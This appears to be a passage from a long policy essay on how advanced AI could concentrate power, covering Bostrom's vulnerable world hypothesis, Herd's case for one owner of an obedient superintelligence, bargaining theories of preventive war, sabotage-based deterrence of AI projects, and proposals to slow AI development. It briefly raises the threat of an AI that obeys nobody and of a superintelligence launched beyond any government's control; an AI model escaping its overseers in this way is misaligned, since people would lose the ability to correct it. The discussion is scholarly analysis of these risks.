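Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a more specific reason why the world might need much stronger enforcement. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

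Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball. To make one, a state needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to produce. But nobody knew this when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some glass and a piece of metal were enough. Other scientists would have found the method, so governments could not have kept it secret for long, and they could hardly have removed all glass and metal from the world. Many cities would have been destroyed even if only a tiny fraction of people wanted to destroy one.

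The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even crimes that almost everyone condemns. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where countries' vital security interests are at stake. People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

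He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | Policing that stops attacks in advance |
| 2a | Powerful actors have a strong incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Global governance |
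| 2b | Many people each gain from doing slight damage that adds up to disaster | Global warming several times worse than expected | Global governance, sometimes with policing |
| 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden and disastrous risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if others do not rush ahead |

Type 1 needs preventive policing because deterrence cannot stop everyone. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may be impossible to deter, or over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. Changing people's motives would not help much either, because nobody knows in advance how destructive a weapon will be, and a single user could cause a catastrophe if it is destructive enough. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of such people might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Developing protective technologies first, as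 Buterin also recommends, would gain time but would not be a lasting solution if defence stayed much harder than attack.

Bostrom describes an extreme form of preventive policing in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. An AI watches the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than one per cent of world output. But it would not stop governments from attacking one another, and it might make wars worse by giving states more control over their populations. Type 2a would therefore need global governance. So would Type 1 if some countries refused to police their citizens, because a pandemic weapon made in one of them could kill billions of people worldwide.

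He also thinks it may be too late to build such a surveillance system after the danger appears. It would take years to build, but someone might publish a way to misuse a biological discovery within days of reading about it. Governments could build the system early and leave most of it switched off, although this would make oppression easier in the meantime. He cites the Cold War as evidence that an obvious danger does not guarantee cooperation. Both superpowers feared nuclear war for decades, yet agreed to only limited disarmament.

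Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and makes no overall judgement about whether more surveillance and global governance would be good. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom's argument is still strong as a conditional claim that if a few people could each kill a billion and no defence was possible, almost any other arrangement would be too weak.

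Bostrom's argument requires someone to be able to stop a narrow class of acts that almost everyone opposes. It doesn't follow that one person or country should rule, because several powers might stop those acts together if they had a reliable way to settle disputes. Bostrom notes that a dominant superpower could also do it, but his argument doesn't show that this would be better.

### Herd's argument for secure power

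In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, assumes that developers manage to build a superintelligent AI that obeys instructions, and considers whether one person or a small group should control it. Herd thinks control by a single person might be less dangerous than giving such an AI to many people, though the idea would horrify most people.

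Herd first argues that rulers in the past behaved badly largely because others were competing for their power. A king who lost his throne might be tortured to death along with his family, so he had strong reasons to be ruthless. Rulers also wanted resources that other people had, as when Leopold II of Belgium exploited the people of the Congo for rubber. Many deaths under dictators came from ignorance, because their advisers were afraid to tell them the truth. Herd mentions a Soviet official who promised to triple his region's meat production and then had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years.

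The second step is that a loyal superintelligence would remove these pressures. Its owner would have no rivals to fear, could get honest advice by asking for it, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Herd believes most people wish others more good than harm. He thinks "secure power probably purifies" such people, because over decades or centuries of safety they would reflect on their values, listen to critics and become better.

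The third step of Herd's argument is that there would be no stable equilibrium among many owners of advanced AI. Earlier weapons gave each owner a fairly fixed amount of power, but an advanced AI could invent new weapons and build more powerful AIs. With capabilities changing so quickly, the first to attack might win everything, since an attacker would need only one new weapon that defenders couldn't answer. To prevent this, someone would have to monitor laboratories and computers everywhere, and whoever ran the monitoring would hold most of the power anyway. Herd concludes that having fewer owners may be the least bad option.

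He estimates a 1 to 10 per cent risk that the person who gained control would be so cruel that the outcome would be horrible, though he is very uncertain about this. In his view, a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, and it would be better still if the public could direct the group. He would rather slow down or pause AI development, and recommends concentrating power only because he thinks a pause is unlikely. He also says that spreading today's open-weight models probably makes the world safer. He prefers concentration partly because an AI might not obey anyone, and more people building advanced AI means more chances to build one like that. Without this danger, he would be undecided.

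### Objections to secure power

Herd wrote his essay after debating cousin_it, a pseudonymous writer who expects rule by one person or a few to end terribly. Cousin_it also uses Leopold, but draws a different lesson. Leopold treated Belgians fairly well while his agents brutalised the Congolese. His character was the same in both places, so cousin_it attributes the difference in treatment to how much power he had over each group. The comparison is useful but doesn't decide the question, because Leopold also wanted rubber from the Congo and Herd's ruler would not need to take anything.

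Cousin_it replies that people can suffer even when a ruler doesn't need them. The early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans, and it drove them off their land. Herd can say that this too was a fight over resources. But a ruler with endless resources, whom nobody could stop, might still want to remake his subjects to fit his religion or ideology, or replace them with creatures he liked better.

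People usually have to beat others to reach the top, and Herd accepts that this contest favours bad people and makes them worse, though he thinks the powerful are only modestly worse than average. But the final contest for a superintelligence would have the highest stakes in history, so by his own reasoning it should have the worst effect on its winner. The winner would make his first decisions, which might include killing his rivals, before any long period of safety had improved him.

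It is also doubtful that he would want honest advice. Rulers have often preferred advisers who agree with them, and cousin_it expects them to want the same from AI. Herd answers that the ruler would have to ask the AI to flatter him, and would remember having done so. That might embarrass some people, but many would probably tell the AI to be more supportive and never think about it again. Comfort could also keep him from changing his values, since people often change them after something goes wrong, and very little would go wrong for him.

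Herd's argument has no historical test. He says that history looks so bad for his case because no ruler has ever been secure enough to show what he predicts. A commenter mocked this as "the real dictatorship has never been tried". That is a little unfair, because Herd's premise is new, but it also means that he can't draw on direct historical evidence. He relies instead on indirect evidence from psychology and his reading of history. For one of his main examples, serfdom in Russia, he says that everything he knows about the period came from asking two AI models.

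His estimate also covers only one ruler, who he assumes could hold power indefinitely. If power instead passed from one person to another, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being as bad as Herd fears, the chance of at least one such ruler in ten would be about 40 per cent. That ruler could end the succession if he were able to prevent his own removal. The chance over ten rulers would be about 10 per cent if each had a 1 per cent chance of being that bad, and about 65 per cent if each had a 10 per cent chance.

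Herd's strongest argument is that the alternative is dangerous. Cousin_it thinks defences will improve along with weapons, so small groups will still be unable to threaten the whole world. An AI in one basement might cure a virus made in another, and a large state could detect and stop the largest weapons. But this works only if a defence against every catastrophic weapon arrives in time. A state that could stop everyone else would also be hard to restrain, like whoever controlled Drexler's active shield. Cousin_it still thinks weaker AI in many hands would help people resist abuse. Both writers would prefer that nobody built an AI of this kind, or that it followed human morality instead of its owner's orders.

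### Whether a first power would accept limits

A ruler could have practical reasons to accept limits. Olson's autocrat wants his subjects to invest, but they will hold back if they think he might seize what they build. A court that could overrule him would make his promise not to do so believable, and might increase his revenue. He might also accept laws that protected former rulers if he thought he could lose power one day. These reasons apply only to a ruler who needs his subjects or fears his rivals. Herd's ruler would do neither, so only goodwill could lead him to accept limits. Herd thinks a secure ruler is unlikely to commit to a fixed path, because he would be giving up freedom. Herd finds this reassuring, since the ruler could abandon his early mistakes. But a ruler who wants to keep that freedom probably won't bind himself to respect other people's rights either.

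Olson's explanation of democracy leads to a similar conclusion. He thinks democracy emerges where, as in England after its civil wars, no leader can overpower all the others or withdraw with his followers to a separate territory. A singleton can by definition prevent such a stalemate. If Olson is right, it would be a mistake to wait for a secure singleton to become democratic, and its founders would have to limit its power while it still depended on them.

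The first power might be a group whose members could not act alone. Suppose five governments jointly ran a system to detect and stop weapons of mass destruction, and any serious action needed the approval of four. Each would have a reason to keep the rule, since the other four might act against it if it didn't. They could also give the system a narrow mandate, so that it could inspect laboratories but not collect taxes or arrest critics. The arrangement would fail if one government secretly took control of the system's AI or built a better one outside the system. The five would have to agree to all this before any of them was far enough ahead to refuse.

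## The view that conflict comes before a settlement

The five governments in the last example would all gain from an agreement to control a dangerous technology together, but some political scientists think a fast change in power can make such an agreement impossible. The side that is about to fall behind may attack first, even if everyone understands the situation and would prefer peace.

### Why a costly fight needs explaining

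War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would have done better to agree on its outcome beforehand. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats the fact that countries still go to war as the central puzzle about war. He argues that an explanation must show why they can't settle on one of the divisions they both prefer, and that it isn't enough to point out that no world government stops them from fighting.

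Sometimes each side knows things that the other doesn't, and has a motive to lie about them. In 1904, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, so they made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew more than Russia did about its own largely untested army. But Japan couldn't correct Russia's mistake by talking, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. A government with a secret AI system would have a similar problem, because proving what the system could do might help rivals copy it or prepare for it.

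Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, doubts that secrets can explain long wars. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of how strong and determined the other is. Learning more can even make war more likely. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and went to war once it was fairly sure he wanted more than it would ever concede.

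Rivals may also fight because they can't divide what they want. Two princes cannot both sit on the same throne, and two countries cannot both be first to build a decisive weapon. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, since rivals can usually trade something else, take turns or draw lots. Powell argues that if a war would give one prince a 60 per cent chance of the throne, a lottery with the same odds would give both princes the same chances without the destruction. But the loser could still go to war afterwards. Powell concludes that the real obstacle is the commitment problem, because nobody can make the loser keep the bargain.

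### A bargain that nobody can keep

A simple example shows how the commitment problem works. Two sides divide 100 a year for five years. Either can start a war, in which each side loses 20 and the winner takes everything still to be divided. They are equally strong now, but one is developing a technology that will make it much stronger next year.

If the declining side fights now, it has an even chance of winning all 500, which is worth 0.5 × 500 − 20 = 230. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year. Its chance of winning then falls to 20 per cent, and with four years left it can secure only 0.2 × 400 − 20 = 60. Waiting is therefore worth at most 100 + 60 = 160, so it fights.

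The rising side would like to prevent this, because it too can expect only 230 from a war. It could offer its rival the whole 100 this year and 130 out of the next 400, which would match what the rival expects from fighting and leave 270 for itself. But a year later it could cut the 130 to 60, and its rival would have to accept. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* likewise argues that two states in this position would both prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

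If the declining side's chance falls only to 40 per cent, it could enforce 0.4 × 400 − 20 = 140 later, so waiting is worth up to 240 and peace holds. The break-even point is a fall to 37.5 per cent. This assumes that the stronger side will later offer only just enough to avoid a war. If the declining side could instead claim everything that peace saves, the break-even point would be 27.5 per cent. Even then, a fall to 20 per cent would lead to war, since waiting would be worth only 200.

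The declining side in the example attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Neither side is greedy or misinformed. Fearon stresses that they may fully agree about who is stronger and understand each other's motives perfectly.

Germany's position in 1914 was partly like this. Its leaders feared that as Russia's military power grew, it would push harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon doesn't think this caused the First World War by itself. At the start of the crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Their fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk war if Russia refused.

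Powell gives a general condition for when a shift is large enough to cause a war. Let *Δ* be the increase in the rising side's chance of winning, and *d* the share of all future benefits that a war would destroy. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining side attacks when *Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*. The table gives the smallest shift that leads to war for different values of *d*.

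| Share that war destroys | Shift needed for war |
|---|---|
| 5% | more than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | more than 11 percentage points |
| 25% | more than 33 percentage points |
| 50% | impossible |

By this reasoning, a technology that makes attacks cheap and precise is more likely to lead to war than one that makes them extremely destructive. If a war would destroy half of everything, no shift in power could by itself make it worth starting.

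An advantage to striking first can have a similar effect. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. In the five-year example, suppose whoever strikes first has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Each side can then expect 280 from a surprise attack, and no division of 500 can give both that much. If the first striker's chance were below 54 per cent, some division could satisfy both. Powell points out that this is the same problem as before, because a side that decides to keep talking gives its rival the first strike, and so a sudden gain in power. Fearon notes that even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated the advantages of attacking, they didn't conclude that they had to strike no matter what diplomacy achieved.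 He thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

### Ways out of the trap

A slower shift gives the sides time to adjust their bargain. For example, the declining side's chance might still fall from 50 to 20 per cent, but over four years instead of one.

| Year | Declining side's chance of winning | What it could expect from war | What it must receive that year |
|---|---|---|---|
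| 1 | 50% | 230 | 80 |
| 2 | 42.5% | 150 | 65 |
| 3 | 35% | 85 | 50 |
| 4 | 27.5% | 35 | 35 |
| 5 | 20% | 0 | 0 |

The declining side now gets 230 in total without a war, and the rising side gets 270. Each year, the rising side can pay enough to prevent an attack without making a promise that it will later want to break. The rising side ends up just as strong as in the first example, but nobody fights. This is one argument for slowing AI development.

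An outside guarantor could make a fast shift safe too. In the first example, the rising side would gain 70 by paying 60 instead of the 130 it had promised. A guarantor that could fine it more than 70 would make the promise believable. But the guarantor would have to be strong enough to collect the fine after the shift, and Phoenix doubted that existing institutions would be.

The rising side could also share control of whatever is making it stronger. It has a selfish reason to do so, since sharing may save it from an attack. Fearon thinks this explains an old European practice called *compensation*, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains. In the example, the rising side could prevent a war by sharing enough of its technology to keep its rival's chance of winning above 37.5 per cent.

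Sharing is risky when it gives the other side a sudden advantage. In 1939, the Soviet Union wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war even though both wanted to avoid it. In later work that Powell discusses, Fearon showed that two sides can keep the peace by transferring land in small pieces, as long as each piece changes the military balance only slightly. A mountain pass is harder to trade because whoever gets it becomes much stronger at once. The parameters of an AI model are similar, since one copy can transfer the whole capability. Access to computing power is easier to share gradually, and the provider can withdraw it if the other side breaks the agreement.

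### Deterrence by sabotage

AI could shift power unusually fast if a state used an early lead to build much better systems before others caught up. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that secrets, and especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of war before anyone has a decisive system. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states prevent such a lead by threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects. They call the result *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

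They start from what a state would do if it saw a rival about to gain control over everyone else. It might secretly disrupt the rival's training runs, openly attack its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every state expected this response, none would gain much by trying to dominate the others. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make them easier for outsiders to monitor.

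Sabotage can replace war and leave the declining side better off. In the first example, suppose the declining side could spend 10 on an operation that permanently cancelled the shift. The two sides would remain equally strong, and if they divided the 500 equally, the declining side would have 240 left, more than the 230 it could expect from war. But if its rival kept restarting the project and it had to repeat the operation in each of the first four years, it would have only 210, and war might then look like the better choice.

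Powell describes a similar danger in ordinary deterrence. In 1953, President Eisenhower apparently believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but wondered whether it could bear the cost for long enough. He wrote to his secretary of state that the expense of deterring the Soviets indefinitely might drive the country to war or to "some form of dictatorial government".

States have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's, and suggests that a similar threat could become the default between AI powers. These precedents are better evidence that states will try sabotage than that it will deter anyone. North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons, and none of these cases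 involved two states deterring each other by threatening sabotage, as MAIM requires.

The same paper says a stable arrangement would need each side to see enough of what the other is doing and be able to disrupt it. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. A state that misses a breakthrough may act too late, while one that misreads an ordinary project may attack needlessly. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligent AI, discusses an earlier proposal for an international agreement backed by airstrikes on rogue data centres. That proposal assumes that outsiders can detect some level of AI progress and interrupt it early enough to stop anyone from building smarter-than-human systems; otherwise, threatening to attack at that level would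 be of little use.

Monitoring could also make sabotage easier. A state that lets rivals look inside its data centres may show them where to strike, so it has a reason to hide its most important work. It might promise to keep everything open, but rivals would find that promise hardest to trust just as the work became decisive.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence could slow both sides down. But it warns that attacks could escalate, and that AI may help defenders detect and stop covert sabotage. Missile strikes would then be the only credible threat left, which would be much more dangerous. This complicates Buterin's case for better defences, because defences that protect a project aimed at dominance could remove the mildest ways of stopping it. Defences that protect people from attack still help preserve a balance.

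In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They say capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it would be better to turn that impulse into stable deterrence. This is a good argument for preparing for such threats, for example by agreeing on channels for warnings. It doesn't show that preparation would be enough, especially if each side can hide the work the other most needs to see.

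### When a government loses ground at home

A government can also lose power to its own society. In the Foundation for American Innovation's essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023), the policy writer Samuel Hammond describes how AI might cause this. He asks readers to imagine cheap glasses that let people see through walls and clothing. People could learn to live with less privacy, line their walls with lead, or let the state inspect everyone's glasses. They couldn't rely on an agreement not to use the glasses, because each person would still want a pair. Hammond thinks AI will create similar problems throughout society, and that liberal democracy may give way to either a state that watches everyone or the collapse of the state.

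He expects liberal governments to weaken because companies adopt AI faster and have fewer legal limits on how they use it. In the second Foundation for American Innovation essay, he imagines an almost perfect lie detector that works from recordings. The American constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves, so a court might be unable to use the detector on an unwilling defendant. But an employer could secretly use it on a recording of a worker, and a law against this would be very hard to enforce. As private organisations became better at keeping order, people would rely on them more and on the state less.

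Technology can also strengthen the state. Hammond cites research which found that railways and telegraphs helped the American federal bureaucracy grow in the nineteenth century, because they let politicians monitor distant officials more closely. AI could do the same for governments that adopt it, so his prediction of decline depends mainly on how slowly governments change.

The third Foundation for American Innovation essay describes a future in which the American government hardly adapts. Hammond offers its dates as informed speculation. In the early 2030s, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, tax revenue falls and regulators can no longer keep track of the economy. Later in the decade, neighbourhoods buy their own drones and share camera networks that recognise burglars. By the 2040s, many cities have become company towns with checkpoints, and most people who can't afford private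 security stay inside protected areas. Countries have become police states or monarchies, failed states, or open societies with strong AI-based governments. Engineers in one free city are about to switch on a superintelligence, and no government can stop them. Hammond argues that lesser effects of AI could destroy the institutions that people will need when the greatest danger arrives.

Hammond's historical model is the printing press. Cheap printing helped English religious and political dissenters find one another, and in 1643, during the civil war, Parliament's control of the press all but collapsed. Elsewhere in Europe, growing states fought for decades before the Peace of Westphalia brought mutual recognition of borders. The comparison is suggestive, but the press was already two centuries old when the English war began. Hammond accepts that the war had many causes and says that it came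 when printing was growing fastest. This helps explain the delay, but doesn't show that England would have stayed peaceful without printing. In a later interview with the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit concerned with technology's effects on society, he said he expected AI to bring a similar transition in much less time.

A more recent example is the ride-hailing company Uber, whose ratings and tracking replaced much of what city taxi regulators did. By Hammond's account, the taxis' share of trips in places like New York fell from about 90 to 10 per cent in five years. City governments lost much of their control over one trade, but they kept their police, courts and taxes. The state would collapse as he describes only if losses like this spread to the functions it uses to enforce its other rules. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses the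 term "absent Leviathan" for a state that has become too weak.

The commitment problem can explain why such a decline might turn violent. A company may promise to keep obeying the government, but the government can put little trust in that promise if it will soon be unable to punish the company for breaking it. A government that expects to lose this power has a reason to act while it still can. Hammond expects governments to be tempted by totalitarian controls as soon as they recognise AI as a threat to their sovereignty. He would rather they used AI themselves, gave up functions that AI makes obsolete and negotiated a new social contract. In terms of the example, this would make the shift in power smaller and give both sides time to adjust.

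### Whether imbalance causes war or prevents it

If shifts in power are so dangerous, one might expect far more wars. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if he was right, his claim covers only cases that ended in war. To judge how dangerous shifts in power are, one would also have to count those that passed peacefully. The United States overtook Britain without fighting it, and the Soviet Union built a large nuclear arsenal without being attacked, although Eisenhower had considered attacking first. Fearon also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that fear of decline rarely causes a war by itself.

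These peaceful cases are consistent with the bargaining model, because America's rise took decades and a war with the Soviet Union might have been too destructive to be worth starting. But they show that a shift in power predicts war poorly unless one also knows how large and fast the shift is and how destructive a war would be, all of which are uncertain with AI.

Scholars also disagree about whether an equal or a lopsided distribution of power is safer. Equally matched sides may both hesitate because neither can be sure of winning, but they may also both expect to win. When one side is clearly stronger, the weaker one usually has good reason to give in. But the stronger side can misjudge its advantage, as Russia did in 1904. Weaker sides also sometimes fight anyway, and Fearon suggests that Finland and the Chechens fought much larger opponents partly to show that they would be hard to subdue.

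Powell's model suggests that peace depends less on how equal the sides are than on whether each gets roughly what it could win by fighting. In the five-year example, two equally strong sides can accept 250 each. If one has an 80 per cent chance of winning, they can accept a split of 400 and 100, because war would be worth only 380 to the stronger side and 80 to the weaker. The danger arises when one side has an 80 per cent chance of winning but the split is still equal, since that side could gain 130 by attacking. Balance and dominance can therefore both be peaceful, and the greatest danger may come during the shift from one to the other. Someone who wants a singleton for the sake of peace would still have to get through that period.

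Once the shift is over, the sides can settle on a division that matches their new strength. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory doesn't explain how fighting gets them to that point, except by destroying one of them.

Parties may also fight over a shift in power that is smaller than they expect or never happens. Suppose the declining side believes its chance of winning will fall to 20 per cent, when it would really fall only to 40. It starts a war worth 230 to it, although peace could have given it as much as 240. Underestimating the decline would keep the peace but leave that side with much less than it expected. A government that had gone to war in 2005 to stop a rival's molecular manufacturing would have fought to prevent a shift that never came. AI companies may add to this danger, because optimistic forecasts that help them raise money could also frighten foreign governments.

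### Who bargains and who pays

The model assumes that each side acts as one person, but leaders can gain from a war that harms their country. Powell illustrates this with a government that fears losing office. Suppose whoever holds power at home takes 80 per cent of what the country gets, and the opposition takes 20. A peace deal would give the country 60 and the government an even chance of staying in office. War would give the country a 60 per cent chance of winning 90, worth 54 on average, but victory would raise the government's chance of staying in office to 90 per cent. The government's members can expect 30 from peace and about 40 from war, so they fight even though the country would do better with the deal. The opposition could prevent the war by promising the government's members a larger share after they leave office, but they have no reason to believe the promise.

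The model does not predict who will win either, because the chances of victory are among its assumptions. In the first example, the declining side attacks with only an even chance of success, so the rival it feared is just as likely to win everything. The calculation would be the same whether a democracy was trying to stop a dictatorship or the reverse.

Even a successful bargain may be unjust to people left out of it. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France postponed a war with Germany by letting it take part of Czechoslovakia, whose government had no seat at the conference. The leading AI powers could make a similar deal by dividing the benefits and control of the technology among themselves. Under the model, they would not have to leave a share for people who could not threaten them.

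## The view that existing institutions can hold if change is slow enough

A declining state has little reason to attack if its rival's new technology will take thirty years to matter. Slow change also gives courts, regulators and companies time to learn how the technology works, write rules for it and start using it before anyone becomes too powerful for them to restrain. There need not be a power vacuum if the institutions that restrain powerful people today can still do so when the technology matures.

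### Why adoption is slower than invention

The best-known case for this view of AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control of them. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that spreads as earlier tools did, not because they think it is unimportant.

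*AI as Normal Technology* separates three stages. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns them into products, and diffusion is when people adopt the products and change how they work. Narayanan, in slides with the same title, uses programming as an example. A large language model is a method and an AI code editor is a product. Some people already use such editors to make simple apps, but adapting to a world in which everyone has software made just for them will take longer.

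Each stage moves at its own speed, so models can improve suddenly without an equally sudden change in how organisations use them. At first, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers.

Diffusion is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. Even if a diagnostic system passes a medical exam, a hospital has to try it on its own patients, connect it to their records, train staff and find out who is liable for errors before relying on it. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks measure progress in methods and are a poor guide to economic effects. They expect adoption in high-stakes fields to lag decades behind capability.

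Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power it has. A model that could plan a military campaign has no power over an army that hasn't connected it to anything. Somebody has to decide to make each connection, and a regulator, insurer or manager can often refuse. They therefore prefer to make society more resilient rather than restrict who may have advanced AI, because restrictions would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to keep it.

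*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. The objection is fair, because a slow start is also consistent with adoption speeding up later. This could happen if, for example, AI systems began to do the work of fitting AI into organisations, whereas people had to redesign factories to use electricity.

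AI adoption has already been fast in software. Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models took only four years to go from struggling with a single line of code to producing most of the code at leading AI companies. He runs one of those companies, Anthropic, so he is well placed to know but also has an interest in the claim. Software is an easy case, because programmers understand the tools and need nobody's permission to use them. Still, AI companies are among the organisations people worry about most, and they seem to be adopting AI faster than the institutions supposed to restrain them.

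### The narrow corridor

Extra time helps only if institutions use it well. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty needs a state strong enough to stop people from dominating one another and a society organised enough to stop the state from dominating it. They borrow Hobbes's name for the state, Leviathan. An Absent Leviathan is too weak, and a Despotic Leviathan is one that society cannot control. They argue that liberty survives only in the corridor between them, under a Shackled Leviathan.

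A country stays in the corridor only if state and society both keep growing stronger. For example, when a state becomes able to collect an income tax, people may respond by demanding the vote and forming parties that watch how the money is spent. Those parties may then ask for schools and pensions, which require a more capable state. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place.

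They don't think rulers can be trusted to restrain one another without pressure from the public. In the Epic of Gilgamesh, the people of Uruk complain that their king abuses them, and the gods create Enkidu, a man strong enough to oppose him. The two fight but become friends, and the people lose their protection. Madison's branches of government could fail in the same way if their members gained more by cooperating than by checking one another.

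Bullock, Hammond and Krier apply the corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They think AGI could push a country out on either side, towards the all-seeing state or the state collapse that Hammond describes in his own essays. They look for these dangers in the decisions of individual officials, the structure of agencies and voters' influence on government. An official deciding welfare claims can notice an unusual case or refuse an unlawful instruction. An automated system might be more consistent, but its designers would have to preserve these abilities deliberately. They recommend technical safeguards, agencies that combine AI with meaningful human oversight, and rules that can adapt as the technology changes.

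Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns how fast a technology spreads, and the theory adds that it also matters how evenly the technology strengthens people. Suppose a state's capacity grows by 30 per cent a year and society's ability to restrain it by 10 per cent. If they start out equal, the state will be about 2.3 times as strong as society after five years. If the rates are 3 and 1 per cent, it will be only 1.1 times as strong. The rates are illustrative, but the example shows that slowing everything down gives society more time, even if the state still gains three times as fast. The theory is hard to test because nobody can measure the width of the corridor, so it is easier to say that a country has left it than to predict when it will.

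### Proposals to slow AI down

People who doubt that adoption will stay slow might try to slow development instead. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". One of their main concerns was AI that helps to build better AI. According to Fortune (2026), they said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They wanted these tools to be ready before anyone had to decide whether to use them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement did not ask for a stop or a pause.

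A company that slowed down alone would mostly help its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would each get 3 if both slowed down and 2 if both raced. If only one raced, it would get 4 and the other would get 1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. A fine of more than 1 for racing would make slowing down the better choice for each. But somebody would have to detect the racing and collect the fine, so the tools that the employees asked for matter more than promises of restraint.

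Amodei went further in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators could tell the public and other companies what was happening inside a laboratory, but they would not slow its work. Neither company could carry out the other two proposals alone.

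The American government had already rejected a pause. Four days before the essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". This is a strong argument against a pause by one country, but a weaker one against the international effort that the employees' statement asked for. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), which reports his remarks, also notes that AI companies have warned about their technology for years while their business kept growing.

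Limiting the pace of development could also protect leading companies from competition. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would keep out competitors. A limit could have this effect even if the companies that proposed it were sincere, because whoever was ahead when it began would probably stay ahead. The people who set the limit would need evidence from outside those companies.

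### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

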